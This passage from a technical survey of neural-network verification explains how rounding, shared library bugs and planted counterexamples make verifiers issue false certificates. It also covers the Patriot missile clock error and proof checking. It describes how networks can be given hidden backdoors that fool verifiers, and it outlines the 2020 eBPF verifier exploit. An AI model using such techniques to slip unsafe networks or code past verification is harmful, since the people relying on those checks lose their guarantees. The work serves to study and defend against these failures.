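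A weight of 10¹⁷ would make an inspector suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With the smallest ω, a typical weight was then only about 6.5 or 2.1. MIPVerify still gave wrong results for at least 92% of these networks with all three solvers, and for all of the networks with any larger ω. Zombori and colleagues also describe adding such a network to a digit classifier as a hidden switch, so that a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers different behaviour while verification gives the same result as for the original classifier. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

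### A correct proof about a different network

A verifier can bound its own rounding errors by calculating with intervals. It rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the exact result always lies inside. But the running network also rounds, and its result may fall outside the interval.

Project slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) illustrate this with a sum whose exact value is 2⁵³ + 2. If a verifier adds 1 and 1 first and then adds 2⁵³, its interval contains only that value. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately rounds both away and gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

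Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this discrepancy in an attack. As Murray describes it, their networks contain backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of additions or the number of digits, instead of by a special input. A verifier can compute correct bounds for the network in exact arithmetic and still miss what the deployed network does. This matters for controllers because developers may verify a network on a workstation and then run it on a different chip. The Continental slides announce two verifiers meant to handle different orders of addition, with a publication in preparation.

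### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Murray tested how much rounding matters when the verifier itself makes no rounding errors. The test used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which has a machine-checked proof and calculates with exact fractions.

This certifier compares the winning class's margin over each other class, which is the difference between their scores, with Lε. Here ε is the largest permitted change to the image and L is a Lipschitz constant, so a change of size ε can reduce the margin by at most Lε. If the margin over one class is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, then Lε is 1.5 and the winning class stays ahead of that class by at least 0.5. L is usually larger than it needs to be, so it seemed possible that the excess would offset any rounding error.

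Murray collected 30 false certificates for each of three networks that run in float32, using specially constructed images. The permitted changes to these images were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In float16, which has 11 binary digits of precision, they were between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

Murray then searched for false certificates that a user might encounter, using ordinary test images and the standard values of ε, which are over 70,000 times as large as those in the float32 examples. The search found none for the three networks as originally trained. Rounding errors in such networks are tiny, and most test images pass the check by a wide margin. The search could not examine every possible change, so it does not rule out false certificates, but it is good evidence that they are rare.

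In a third experiment, Murray altered the networks' weights. In the MNIST network, he added a million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost entirely cancel, and the certifier's answers stay the same. In float32, rounding makes them cancel less precisely. For example, 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3, which the processor rounds to 1,000,000.3125, so subtracting the million leaves 0.3125.

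| Altered network | False certificates found | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

For MNIST, the certifier had approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed the change. These results suggest that rounding is a minor risk for a network that a developer trains normally, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier.

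### A separate bound for rounding

A larger L cannot fix the problem. For any Lipschitz constant, the change in the output must shrink towards zero along with the change in the input, but rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

Murray's repair keeps L for the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs. The bound is calculated layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error from the previous layer by a limited factor that depends on its weights, and it adds rounding errors of its own. The method also checks that no value can become too large for the number format.

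The new certificate uses two such limits on the error in the margin. E₁ applies to the original image and E₂ to every image within the permitted range. The image passes if

margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Subtracting E₁ from the margin that the running network computes for the original image gives a lower limit for that image's exact margin. Subtracting Lε as well gives a lower limit for the exact margin of any permitted image, and then subtracting E₂ gives a lower limit for the margin that the running network computes for that permitted image. If the result is positive for every other class, the running network gives every permitted image the same answer as the original. In the example with a margin of 2 and Lε of 1.5, the rounding limits E₁ and E₂ must add up to less than 0.5.

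The stricter check rejected all the known false certificates. It also rejected some images that are probably robust. Before deployment, developers can recover some of these by also running the network in float64 and measuring how far the float32 values deviate. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for four of the six networks.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding limits | With rounding limits and measurements |
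|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle-physics data) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most certifications because its inputs are large compared with the permitted change. The bound on rounding error grows with the size of the input, while Lε grows only with the permitted change. The extra check removes no certifications in float64 and all of them in float16.

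The method is proved correct in Rocq, but the Python program that implements it has not been proved correct. The bounds hold for any order of additions within a neuron. They do not cover chips that merge several operations into one or use other special arithmetic.

Many network verifiers do not account for rounding error. Murray lists alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum among those that treat both the network's calculations and their own as exact real arithmetic.

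### A game between the controller and the error

A wrong output at one step may be harmless if the controller can correct it at the next. The important question is whether the closed loop stays safe when small errors occur at every step. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends proofs in differential dynamic logic to answer this question. The method covers errors in the sensor reading, the calculation and the motors.

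One of their examples is a variant of the corridor robot that can only drive forward or stop. It may choose any speed v that cannot take it into the wall before the next decision, so εv ≤ d. This control envelope is safe in exact arithmetic, but if the actual speed can differ from the chosen one by up to δ, it is unsafe for any δ > 0. At d = 0, the robot is only permitted to stop, but it may still move forward at speed δ and hit the wall.

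If a robot keeps creeping forward after it should have stopped, stopping earlier only delays the collision, as on the sloping floor. At 0.001 cm/s, a robot 3.5 cm from the wall reaches it in just under an hour. Rounding alone need not cause this creep, because a program can represent a speed of 0 exactly and a decision tree can output it as a constant. A network that calculates its speed from many products may output a value slightly different from 0, and motors may creep regardless of the program's output.

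A robot that can also reverse avoids the problem. At the wall it chooses a speed of −δ, so its actual speed is between −2δ and 0 and it cannot move forward. Teuber and colleagues proved that this works as long as δ is at most half the robot's top speed, so that −2δ is a speed it can reach. If there is a second wall behind the robot, the corridor must also be at least 2δε long, which is how much the robot's position can vary in one round.

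They describe the situation as a game with two players, the controller (Demon) and the error (Angel). Each round has four moves:

1. Angel may alter the sensor reading within stated limits.
2. Demon chooses an action from the control envelope, based on the altered reading.
3. Angel may alter that action within stated limits.
4. Angel decides how the physical system behaves until the next round, within what the plant model allows.

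Demon wins if the system stays safe forever. An envelope is robust if Demon has a strategy that wins whatever Angel does. For this, each state must have at least one action that remains safe after the worst permitted error. To prove robustness, Teuber and colleagues derive a formula in ordinary arithmetic that a computer can decide in principle. The envelope is robust if the formula is true, but it may still be robust if the formula is false, because the formula may be false only due to a state that the system never reaches.

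A robust envelope shows only that a safe choice exists, so a verifier must still check that each choice the learned policy makes remains safe after every permitted error. No policy can pass this check if the envelope is not robust. Testing the envelope first tells engineers whether they need a better policy or a different envelope.

Teuber and colleagues show this with a simple formula in place of a network:

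v = M − 100/(d + 10)

The robot chooses its speed once per unit of time and has a top speed of 10. With M = 10, the formula gives a speed of exactly 0 at the wall, which is safe only if there are no errors. With M = 9.5, it gives −0.5, so the robot backs away. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.25, the chosen speed at the wall is 9.5 − 100/10.25, or about −0.256. If a further error adds 0.25 to the speed, the result is about −0.006, and the robot still backs away. Teuber and colleagues proved that the robot stays safe from every permitted starting distance if neither error exceeds 0.25.

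A known error limit also allows faster arithmetic. The tool Daisy calculates the worst rounding error of a fixed-point program and chooses how many bits each variable needs. A 32-bit version of the formula had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 clock cycles. The proof allows an error of 0.25, so Daisy could reduce the numbers to 17 bits or fewer, which cut the time to 30 cycles. However, the same limit has to cover inaccurate motors, so if the program used the whole 0.25, the motors would have to be exact.

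### Cruise control and collision avoidance

The cruise-control envelope that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer proved safe in 2024 failed the robustness test. It lets a car follow another as long as braking with full force, B, would avoid a crash. At the limit, the car has to brake with exactly B, and any error that weakens the braking causes a collision. For example, a car that closes on another at 20 m/s and brakes at 7.99 m/s² instead of 8 needs about 3 cm more distance to avoid a crash.

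The original theorem is still true, because it assumes exact braking. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope to allow for inexact braking and proved the new one safe and robust. They then verified the network against it with an allowed error of 1.0 in the acceleration. They did the same for a second network that chooses between braking, accelerating and holding speed.

Errors are harder to handle when the controller chooses from a list of actions. An error in a continuous acceleration changes it slightly, but an error in the scores that determine the choice can switch it from accelerating to braking. For some inputs, two scores are exactly equal, so even the smallest error can change the decision. Teuber and colleagues therefore require every decision that could result from an error to be safe, rather than requiring the decision to stay the same.

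They also examined the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks from VCAS, the two that had passed the earlier check for intruders in level flight.

| Network | Verification time, exact arithmetic | Verification time, errors allowed | Uniform precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 32 bits |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 32 bits |
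| VCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 42 bits |
| VCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 42 bits |

Including errors made verification slower but not impractical. The 42 bits matter because many processors work with 32-bit numbers. According to Daisy's analysis, 32-bit fixed point would not keep the error of the VCAS networks within the proved limit. Using 32 bits might still be safe, since Daisy calculates the worst-case error, but the proof would not cover it. Giving variables different numbers of bits saved only about 5 to 6% of the bits in the VCAS networks and did not make them faster.

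These proofs account for rounding in the running policy but not in the verifier. That verifier, N3V, relies partly on nnenum, and Zombori and colleagues noted in 2021 that nnenum deliberately uses unreliable arithmetic for speed. Nothing suggests that the results are wrong, but a complete argument would need either a verifier that bounds its own errors or an independent check of its answers.

Other methods also account for rounding errors. *VeriPhy* uses interval arithmetic in the code that checks a controller's actions. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* accounts for limited precision when constructing controllers, but these controllers are not learned. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* combines bounds on rounding errors with reachable sets for neural controllers, but Teuber and colleagues point out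 that its guarantees cover only a limited time.

### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to the software's calculation of time.

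After the radar detects a possible missile, the software predicts where it should appear next. It then processes only radar signals from the range gate, a region around that point. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software does not find the missile and the battery does not fire.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and, as *The Patriot Missile Failure* explains, multiplied the count by 1/10 in 24-bit fixed-point arithmetic to get seconds. Cutting off the binary digits of 1/10 after 23 places gives

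838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046.

This is too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the count is 3,600,000, so the calculated time is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds, too low. The official figures agree:

| Hours of continuous operation | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
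| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The last column corresponds to a target speed of about 2,000 m/s. GAO elsewhere puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, which would give a shift of about 575 metres after 100 hours. At either speed, the shift after 100 hours is far more than the 137 metres at which the battery could no longer track a target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

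Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. The software then subtracted a time with the old error from one without it, so most of the error remained. If both times had carried the same error, the subtraction would have cancelled it.

The Patriot's designers expected it to operate for only a few hours at one location, against aircraft and slower missiles. On 11 February, Israeli users reported that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. On 21 February, the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

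GAO mentions no formal proof, and Patriot's tracking software was not a learned policy. To catch the error, a proof would have had to account for the rounding of 1/10, and it would then have needed a limit on operating time. The error grew by 0.0000000954 seconds every tenth of a second, so if the largest acceptable error is 0.0687 seconds, the limit is 0.0687/0.0000000954, or about 720,000 tenths of a second (20 hours). The Army had the Israeli data but did not use it to calculate such a limit. Ariane 501 also failed in a number conversion, but because the number was too large for its format, not because a small error grew over time.

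### Finding an aircraft's zone

Rounding can also cause a large error in a single step. Aircraft regularly broadcast their positions to each other and to ground stations. To keep the messages short, the Compact Position Reporting algorithm encodes latitude as a 17-bit number that gives the aircraft's position within a zone but does not identify the zone. One type of message uses zones of 6 degrees, and another uses slightly larger zones. A receiver works out the zone by combining one message of each type.

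With a and b as the two 17-bit numbers, the receiver calculates

(59a − 60b)/2¹⁷ + 1/2

and rounds the result down to a whole number, which identifies the zone. Rounding down turns 3 into 3 but 2.9999999 into 2. An arithmetic error in the seventh decimal place can therefore put the aircraft in a neighbouring zone, 6 degrees or about 670 km away, even though the position within a zone is accurate to a few metres.

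Aaron Dutle and colleagues, in NASA's *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2017), examined the algorithm with the proof assistant PVS. They found that part of the problem was an error in the requirements, because the published conditions for decoding a position correctly were insufficient even in exact arithmetic. They proposed stricter conditions and proved that these are sufficient if nothing is rounded.

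In *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* (2018), Laura Titolo and colleagues rewrote the algorithm's formulas to reduce rounding errors and proved in PVS that the new formulas are equivalent to the standard ones for real numbers. They then used Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to verify that a float64 version meets its accuracy requirement. The algorithm is not a learned policy, and the proof covers the encoding and decoding of positions, not what an aircraft does with them.

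## The verifier

The proofs about the position-reporting program depend on PVS and Frama-C, which are themselves large programs. Guarantees about learned controllers depend on verifiers in the same way, and the theorem that Teuber and colleagues proved for neural controllers assumes that the verifier is sound. Rounding can make this assumption false, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) for every verifier they tested. The assumption can also be false because the verification method is wrong, because a programmer made a mistake in coding a correct method, or because another program that the verifier calls returns a wrong answer.

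### Bounding, splitting and repeating

Most network verifiers follow the same steps as alpha-beta-CROWN. Suppose the corridor robot's policy is a network with two ReLU neurons:

v = 10 × max(0, d − 5.5) − 10 × max(0, d − 8)

The speed v is 0 when the distance d from the wall is at most 5.5 cm, rises to 25 cm/s at 8 cm, and stays at 25 cm/s beyond that. A verifier has to prove that v never exceeds 25 cm/s when d is between 0 and 10 cm.

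1. Bound: over this range, the first max is between 0 and 4.5 and the other is between 0 and 2. The speed is therefore at most 10 × 4.5 − 10 × 0 = 45. This is too high to prove the property, although no distance actually produces 45.
2. Split: the verifier cuts the range in two at 8 cm.
3. Repeat: from 0 to 8 cm, the first max is at most 2.5 and the other is 0, so v is at most 25. From 8 to 10 cm, both neurons are active, and v = 10(d − 5.5) − 10(d − 8). The d cancels, so v is exactly 25. Both pieces pass, and the property holds.

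The last piece passes only because the verifier represents the neurons' values as formulas in d. If it stored only a range for each neuron, the bound would approach 25 with further splitting but never reach it.

Verifiers can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a neuron, treating it as active in one case and inactive in the other. Many first run an attack, a quick search that uses the network's gradients to look for an input that violates the property. If the attack finds one, the property is false and the verifier can stop.

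The method is sound if every bound covers all the values that can occur and the pieces together cover the whole range. If a bound is slightly too tight or the verifier loses a piece, it may issue a false certificate that looks exactly like a correct one.

### A calculation that stopped too early

Some verifiers calculate a probability instead of answering yes or no. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm take a model in which each step has several possible outcomes with known probabilities, and calculate how likely the system is to reach a bad state. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Edoardo Bacci and David Parker, 2020) applies this technique to neural controllers and bounds the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, so the calculation ends after those steps. The probability of ever failing is harder to calculate, because the tool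 needs a rule for when to stop.

The standard method, value iteration, begins with an estimate of 0 for every state that is not already bad. In each round, a state's new estimate is the average of the estimates for the states that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The estimates rise towards the true values, and tools commonly stopped when a round changed them by less than a small threshold, such as one in a million.

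An extreme example shows what can go wrong. In each step, a robot crashes with probability 0.0000001, finishes its job with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. Crashing and finishing are equally likely, so the true probability of a crash is 0.5. The estimate x changes in each round to

0.0000001 + 0.9999998x.

The tool's estimate starts at 0 and is 0.0000001 after one round. Because this change is below the threshold, the tool stops and reports a probability that is five million times too low. The program works as designed, but the design mistakenly treats a small change as a sign of a small remaining error. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early always understates the danger. Christel Baier and colleagues warned in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017) that such results can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

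Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege described a repair, interval iteration, in *Reachability in MDPs* (2014). The tool also calculates an upper estimate, which starts at 1 and falls, and stops only when the two estimates are close together. The true value lies between them. In the example, each round multiplies the gap by 0.9999998, so bringing it below one in a million takes about 69 million rounds.

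If a parked robot stays parked forever, the upper estimate of its crash probability always equals its own previous value, so it would stay at 1 although the robot never crashes. The tool therefore has to find such endless loops and treat them separately before computing the upper estimate. PRISM and Storm now both offer interval iteration.

### Counterexamples planted in networks

Coding errors in a verifier are hard to find by testing because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult verification problem. At the 2023 network verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported success on every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool could contradict it, but the result later turned out to be unsound.

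Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by training networks that contain known counterexamples. The networks are small image-style classifiers with random inputs. For each input with a planted counterexample, Zhou and colleagues chose a random point near the edge of the permitted changes and a wrong class for that point. Training then had two conflicting goals:

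- At the chosen point, the wrong class has to win. A lead of more than 0.01 earns no extra reward, because a large lead would make the point easier for attacks to find.
- Everywhere that an attack looks, the right class has to win. The training program keeps the attack results from the latest 300 training rounds, because a network that learns to resist a new attack can become vulnerable to an old one again.

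They then attacked the networks much harder, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second package of attacks. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. A verifier that reports "proved" for any of these 206 problems is wrong, because each has a known counterexample.

The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not handle the transformers, so they were tested on only 186 of the problems.

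| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Tanh networks and transformers |
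| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None |

An average-pooling layer moves a window across an image and outputs the average brightness inside it at each position. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. If the kernel size and stride are equal, the windows lie side by side and each pixel belongs to only one. With a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2, a row of five pixels has two windows, and the middle pixel belongs to both. Brightening that pixel by 0.3 raises both averages by 0.1. If the next layer adds the averages, its output rises by 0.2, but a calculation based on separate windows may allow for only 0.1.

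The auto_LiRPA library was written as if stride and kernel size were always equal. When they differed, it calculated unsound bounds without warning. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA, so both had the same bug. Someone who ran one to check the other would have got the same false result from both. Matching results are evidence only to the extent that the tools do not share the code that might be wrong. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the correction.

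Marabou's false proofs seem to have a different cause. Its developers suspect Marabou's connection to part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that many verifiers call, but they have not found the exact fault. The 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs on the tanh networks.

Many other problems produced no false proof. On networks with one convolutional layer, alpha-beta-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 45% of the ordinary problems but none of the 36 with a hidden counterexample, so it was not avoiding false proofs just by failing to answer.

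Planted counterexamples can reveal false proofs but not false alarms. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks for which the property certainly holds. One construction starts with the function

t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β),

which equals t for every x between α and β. If the permitted inputs all lie in that range, the rest of the network always receives t, so its output is constant however large and complicated it is. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers with such networks. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in a step that simplifies specifications containing "or".

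General-purpose software verifiers also make mistakes on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 problems written as C programs, and about 3% of the verdicts were wrong.

### Thirteen verifiers in competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly network verification competition, awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives zero for an "unknown" or a timeout. Under these rules, a tool can gain on average from answers that are far less reliable than a proof should be, because its expected score is positive whenever its probability p of being right satisfies 10p > 150(1 − p), which means p > 15/16, or about 94%.

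SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". It gave only two wrong answers in 2026, fewer than some tools with sound methods, so a low error count in the competition is weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

When tools disagree about whether a property holds, a valid counterexample settles the question. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so contradictory answers could both count as correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its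 points, and tools that reported a proof lose none.

Results on 50 adaptive cruise controller problems suggest that such ties still happen. Alpha-beta-CROWN received points for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received points for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 = 51, different tools must have received full points for a proof and a counterexample on at least one problem, probably because of the tolerance.

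The next table covers the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its middle column counts wrong answers together with claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
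| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | None listed | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | None listed | 2,679 |
| Bright | None listed | 2,048 |
| NNV | None listed | 1,991 |
| n2v | None listed | 1,677 |

Verifiers are also penalised for invalid counterexamples, so these numbers are not counts of false proofs. Agate, an early prototype by a single developer, wrote invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug. It received 661 penalties in a set of sentence-classification problems, 662 of which have a counterexample. It probably detected nearly all of these violations but failed to document them, an error that does not make anyone trust an unsafe network. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties in the same set and the other 8 on SoundnessBench problems. The published totals do not show how many of them were for false proofs.

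*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could avoid penalties by never answering "proved". The 2026 set also included properties that hold, and five tools each proved 14.

Another set consists of logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as networks. Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and alpha-beta-CROWN each got all 100 right. This is better evidence of correctness than having no known errors on problems whose answers nobody knows.

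The vision transformer problems were again a weak point of the competition. ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, managed 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, and the organisers awarded full points for them. But Marabou had the same perfect result in 2023, and these problems could hardly have exposed an error. Their designers had removed nearly all cases with a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

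Vibecheck, which came second, was largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used it to build the tool in two months. The tool's record was at least as clean as those of tools people had developed for years, including on the SoundnessBench problems. The caution about clean records also applies to Vibecheck, because 1,947 of its answers were claims of proof.

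Tools for the closed loop face no comparable test. Sasaki and colleagues write that their competition deliberately does not rank the results, and they describe neither planted counterexamples nor penalties for wrong answers. The organisers run every tool on the same machine, which shows that the results are repeatable but not that they are correct, since a bug would be repeatable too. The lack of checking shows in one entry, a problem about controlling a rotating body. The summary table lists immrax as having refuted the property, while the text describes immrax as having verified it.

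The other three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, never contradicted each other when more than one of them decided a problem. CROWN-Reach relies on auto_LiRPA, but CORA and JuliaReach have their own methods for networks and for the plant. Agreement among these three is therefore more convincing than agreement between alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, although all three could still misread a problem in the same way.

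### Proofs that a small program can check

Testing the bounds during verification is a safeguard that takes little computation. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the resulting values lie inside the calculated bounds. A value outside them proves that the verifier has an error, even if the final answer is right. The check can still miss errors because it covers only the sampled inputs.

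Proving the whole verifier correct would be more thorough, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a mature tool, which is a complex library running on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm. The verifier then doesn't have to be free of bugs, because the checker should reject the proof if a bug leads to a false result.

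Isac, Barrett and colleagues developed this approach for Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree whose branches record how the verifier split the problem. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers showing that that piece of the problem contains no counterexample.

For the two-neuron policy, consider the piece from 8 to 10 cm. If a and b are the values of the neurons, the piece has the equations a = d − 5.5 and b = d − 8, and the speed is v = 10a − 10b. A counterexample would also need v > 25. The proof for this piece consists of the multipliers 10 and −10. The checker multiplies the two equations by them and adds the results:

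10a − 10b = 10(d − 5.5) − 10(d − 8) = 25.

So v is 25, which contradicts v > 25. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding them among thousands of constraints is hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Avoiding division makes the checker less prone to numerical errors. It must also confirm that the branches cover every case. If the proof for one piece fails, the user gets a warning, although the property may still be true.

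A large network may need an enormous number of pieces, and the proof has to cover all of them. This is probably unavoidable in general, because if every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most experts do not expect. But verifiers record many intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing them made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

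Another limitation is that existing proof-producing verifiers did not support abstraction, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Many verifiers use abstraction to handle large networks, first replacing the network with a simpler one that allows at least as many outputs. Elboher and colleagues divide the proof into two parts, one showing that the simpler network is safe and the other that it includes everything the original can do. Existing tools can produce the first part, and the paper presents a method for the second, in work they describe as preliminary.

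VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a long-term goal. This requirement would remove the competition's main weakness, since the organisers could then directly check a verifier's claim to have proved a property, as they already check counterexamples. For the vancomycin controller, a checkable proof could replace the axiom that brings the network verifier's unconfirmed answer into Rocq.

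### Bugs in the checkers

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a proof checker has to meet a higher standard than the verifier, because nothing comes after it to catch its mistakes. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it could have bugs and make rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language and prover. The new checker comes with formal proofs about its algorithm, including a proof of Farkas' lemma.

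This moves the trust from the C++ program to Imandra. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean try to limit what people must trust to a small core program, called the kernel, which has to accept every step of a proof however it was found. Kernels contain errors too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that developers had found one critical bug a year on average in Rocq, then called Coq. One such bug, in a component that speeds up calculations, confused some of the alternatives in a data type with more than 256 of them. This made it possible to prove that two different values were equal, and any statement follows from such a contradiction.

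Sozeau and colleagues wrote a new checker for most of Coq's language and proved it correct in Coq. They had to assume one central property of the logic, because a theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

A person is unlikely to use a kernel bug by accident, since triggering one usually takes a strange construction. The risk may be greater when a program searches for proofs, because a search that counts every accepted proof as a success could find a kernel bug, much as training can find bugs in a simulator. Checking the finished proof with a second, independently written checker helps, and several exist for Lean.

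The Linux operating system contains a verifier that attackers have a strong reason to deceive. A mechanism called eBPF lets users load small programs, written in ordinary code rather than learned, into the system's core, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program could take over the machine, so the verifier examines each one before it runs. It calculates a range of possible values for every register, a storage location in the processor, much as a neural network verifier does for every neuron. It rejects the program if a memory access might fall outside the permitted area.

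In 2020, Manfred Paul demonstrated an attack on this verifier at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. It exploited an error in how the verifier handled the lower half of a 64-bit register. Suppose the verifier has established that a register is between 1 and 2³² + 1. The lower 32 bits of both limits are 1, so the verifier would conclude that the lower half of the register must be 1, even though the register could also hold 2, whose lower half is 2. Paul used this discrepancy to construct a number that the verifier treated as 0 but that was actually 1. Multiplying that number by a large offset gave the program access to memory far outside its area, which let an ordinary user gain full control of the computer. The verifier had in effect issued a false certificate because of a wrong bound, the same kind of error as the one in auto_LiRPA.

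Linux developers removed the faulty code, and many versions of Linux no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs. *Verifying the Verifier* (Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that translates the range calculations in the Linux source code into logical formulas and checks whether the ranges always contain the true values. Vishwanathan and colleagues applied it to 16 versions of Linux, found new bugs in older ones, and proved the range calculations sound in 5.19, the latest version they examined. The proof does not cover the rest of the eBPF verifier, and someone has to repeat the check whenever developers change the range calculations.

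## Checking the whole chain from model to machine

The proofs about Linux's range calculations, compilers and proof checkers each cover one link between a mathematical description and a running machine. The links also have to fit together, and the seL4 project was concerned that they might not if it used CompCert.

Bohrer and colleagues tried to cover as many steps from model to machine as they could with a single theorem. Their toolchain, VeriPhy, automatically turns a verified model, such as the corridor robot's, into a program that runs on the robot. The theorem does not depend on how the policy works, so the policy could be a neural network.

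### From a formula to an executable

VeriPhy works in four steps:

1. A person proves the safety formula in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. The person usually supplies the invariant, and the prover does most of the rest.
2. VeriPhy uses the ModelPlex method to generate a wrapper, called a sandbox, around a policy that nobody has verified.
3. It replaces the real numbers in the sandbox's checks with intervals of 32-bit integers.
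4. It writes the sandbox as a program in CakeML, a functional programming language. CakeML's verified compiler translates the program into machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

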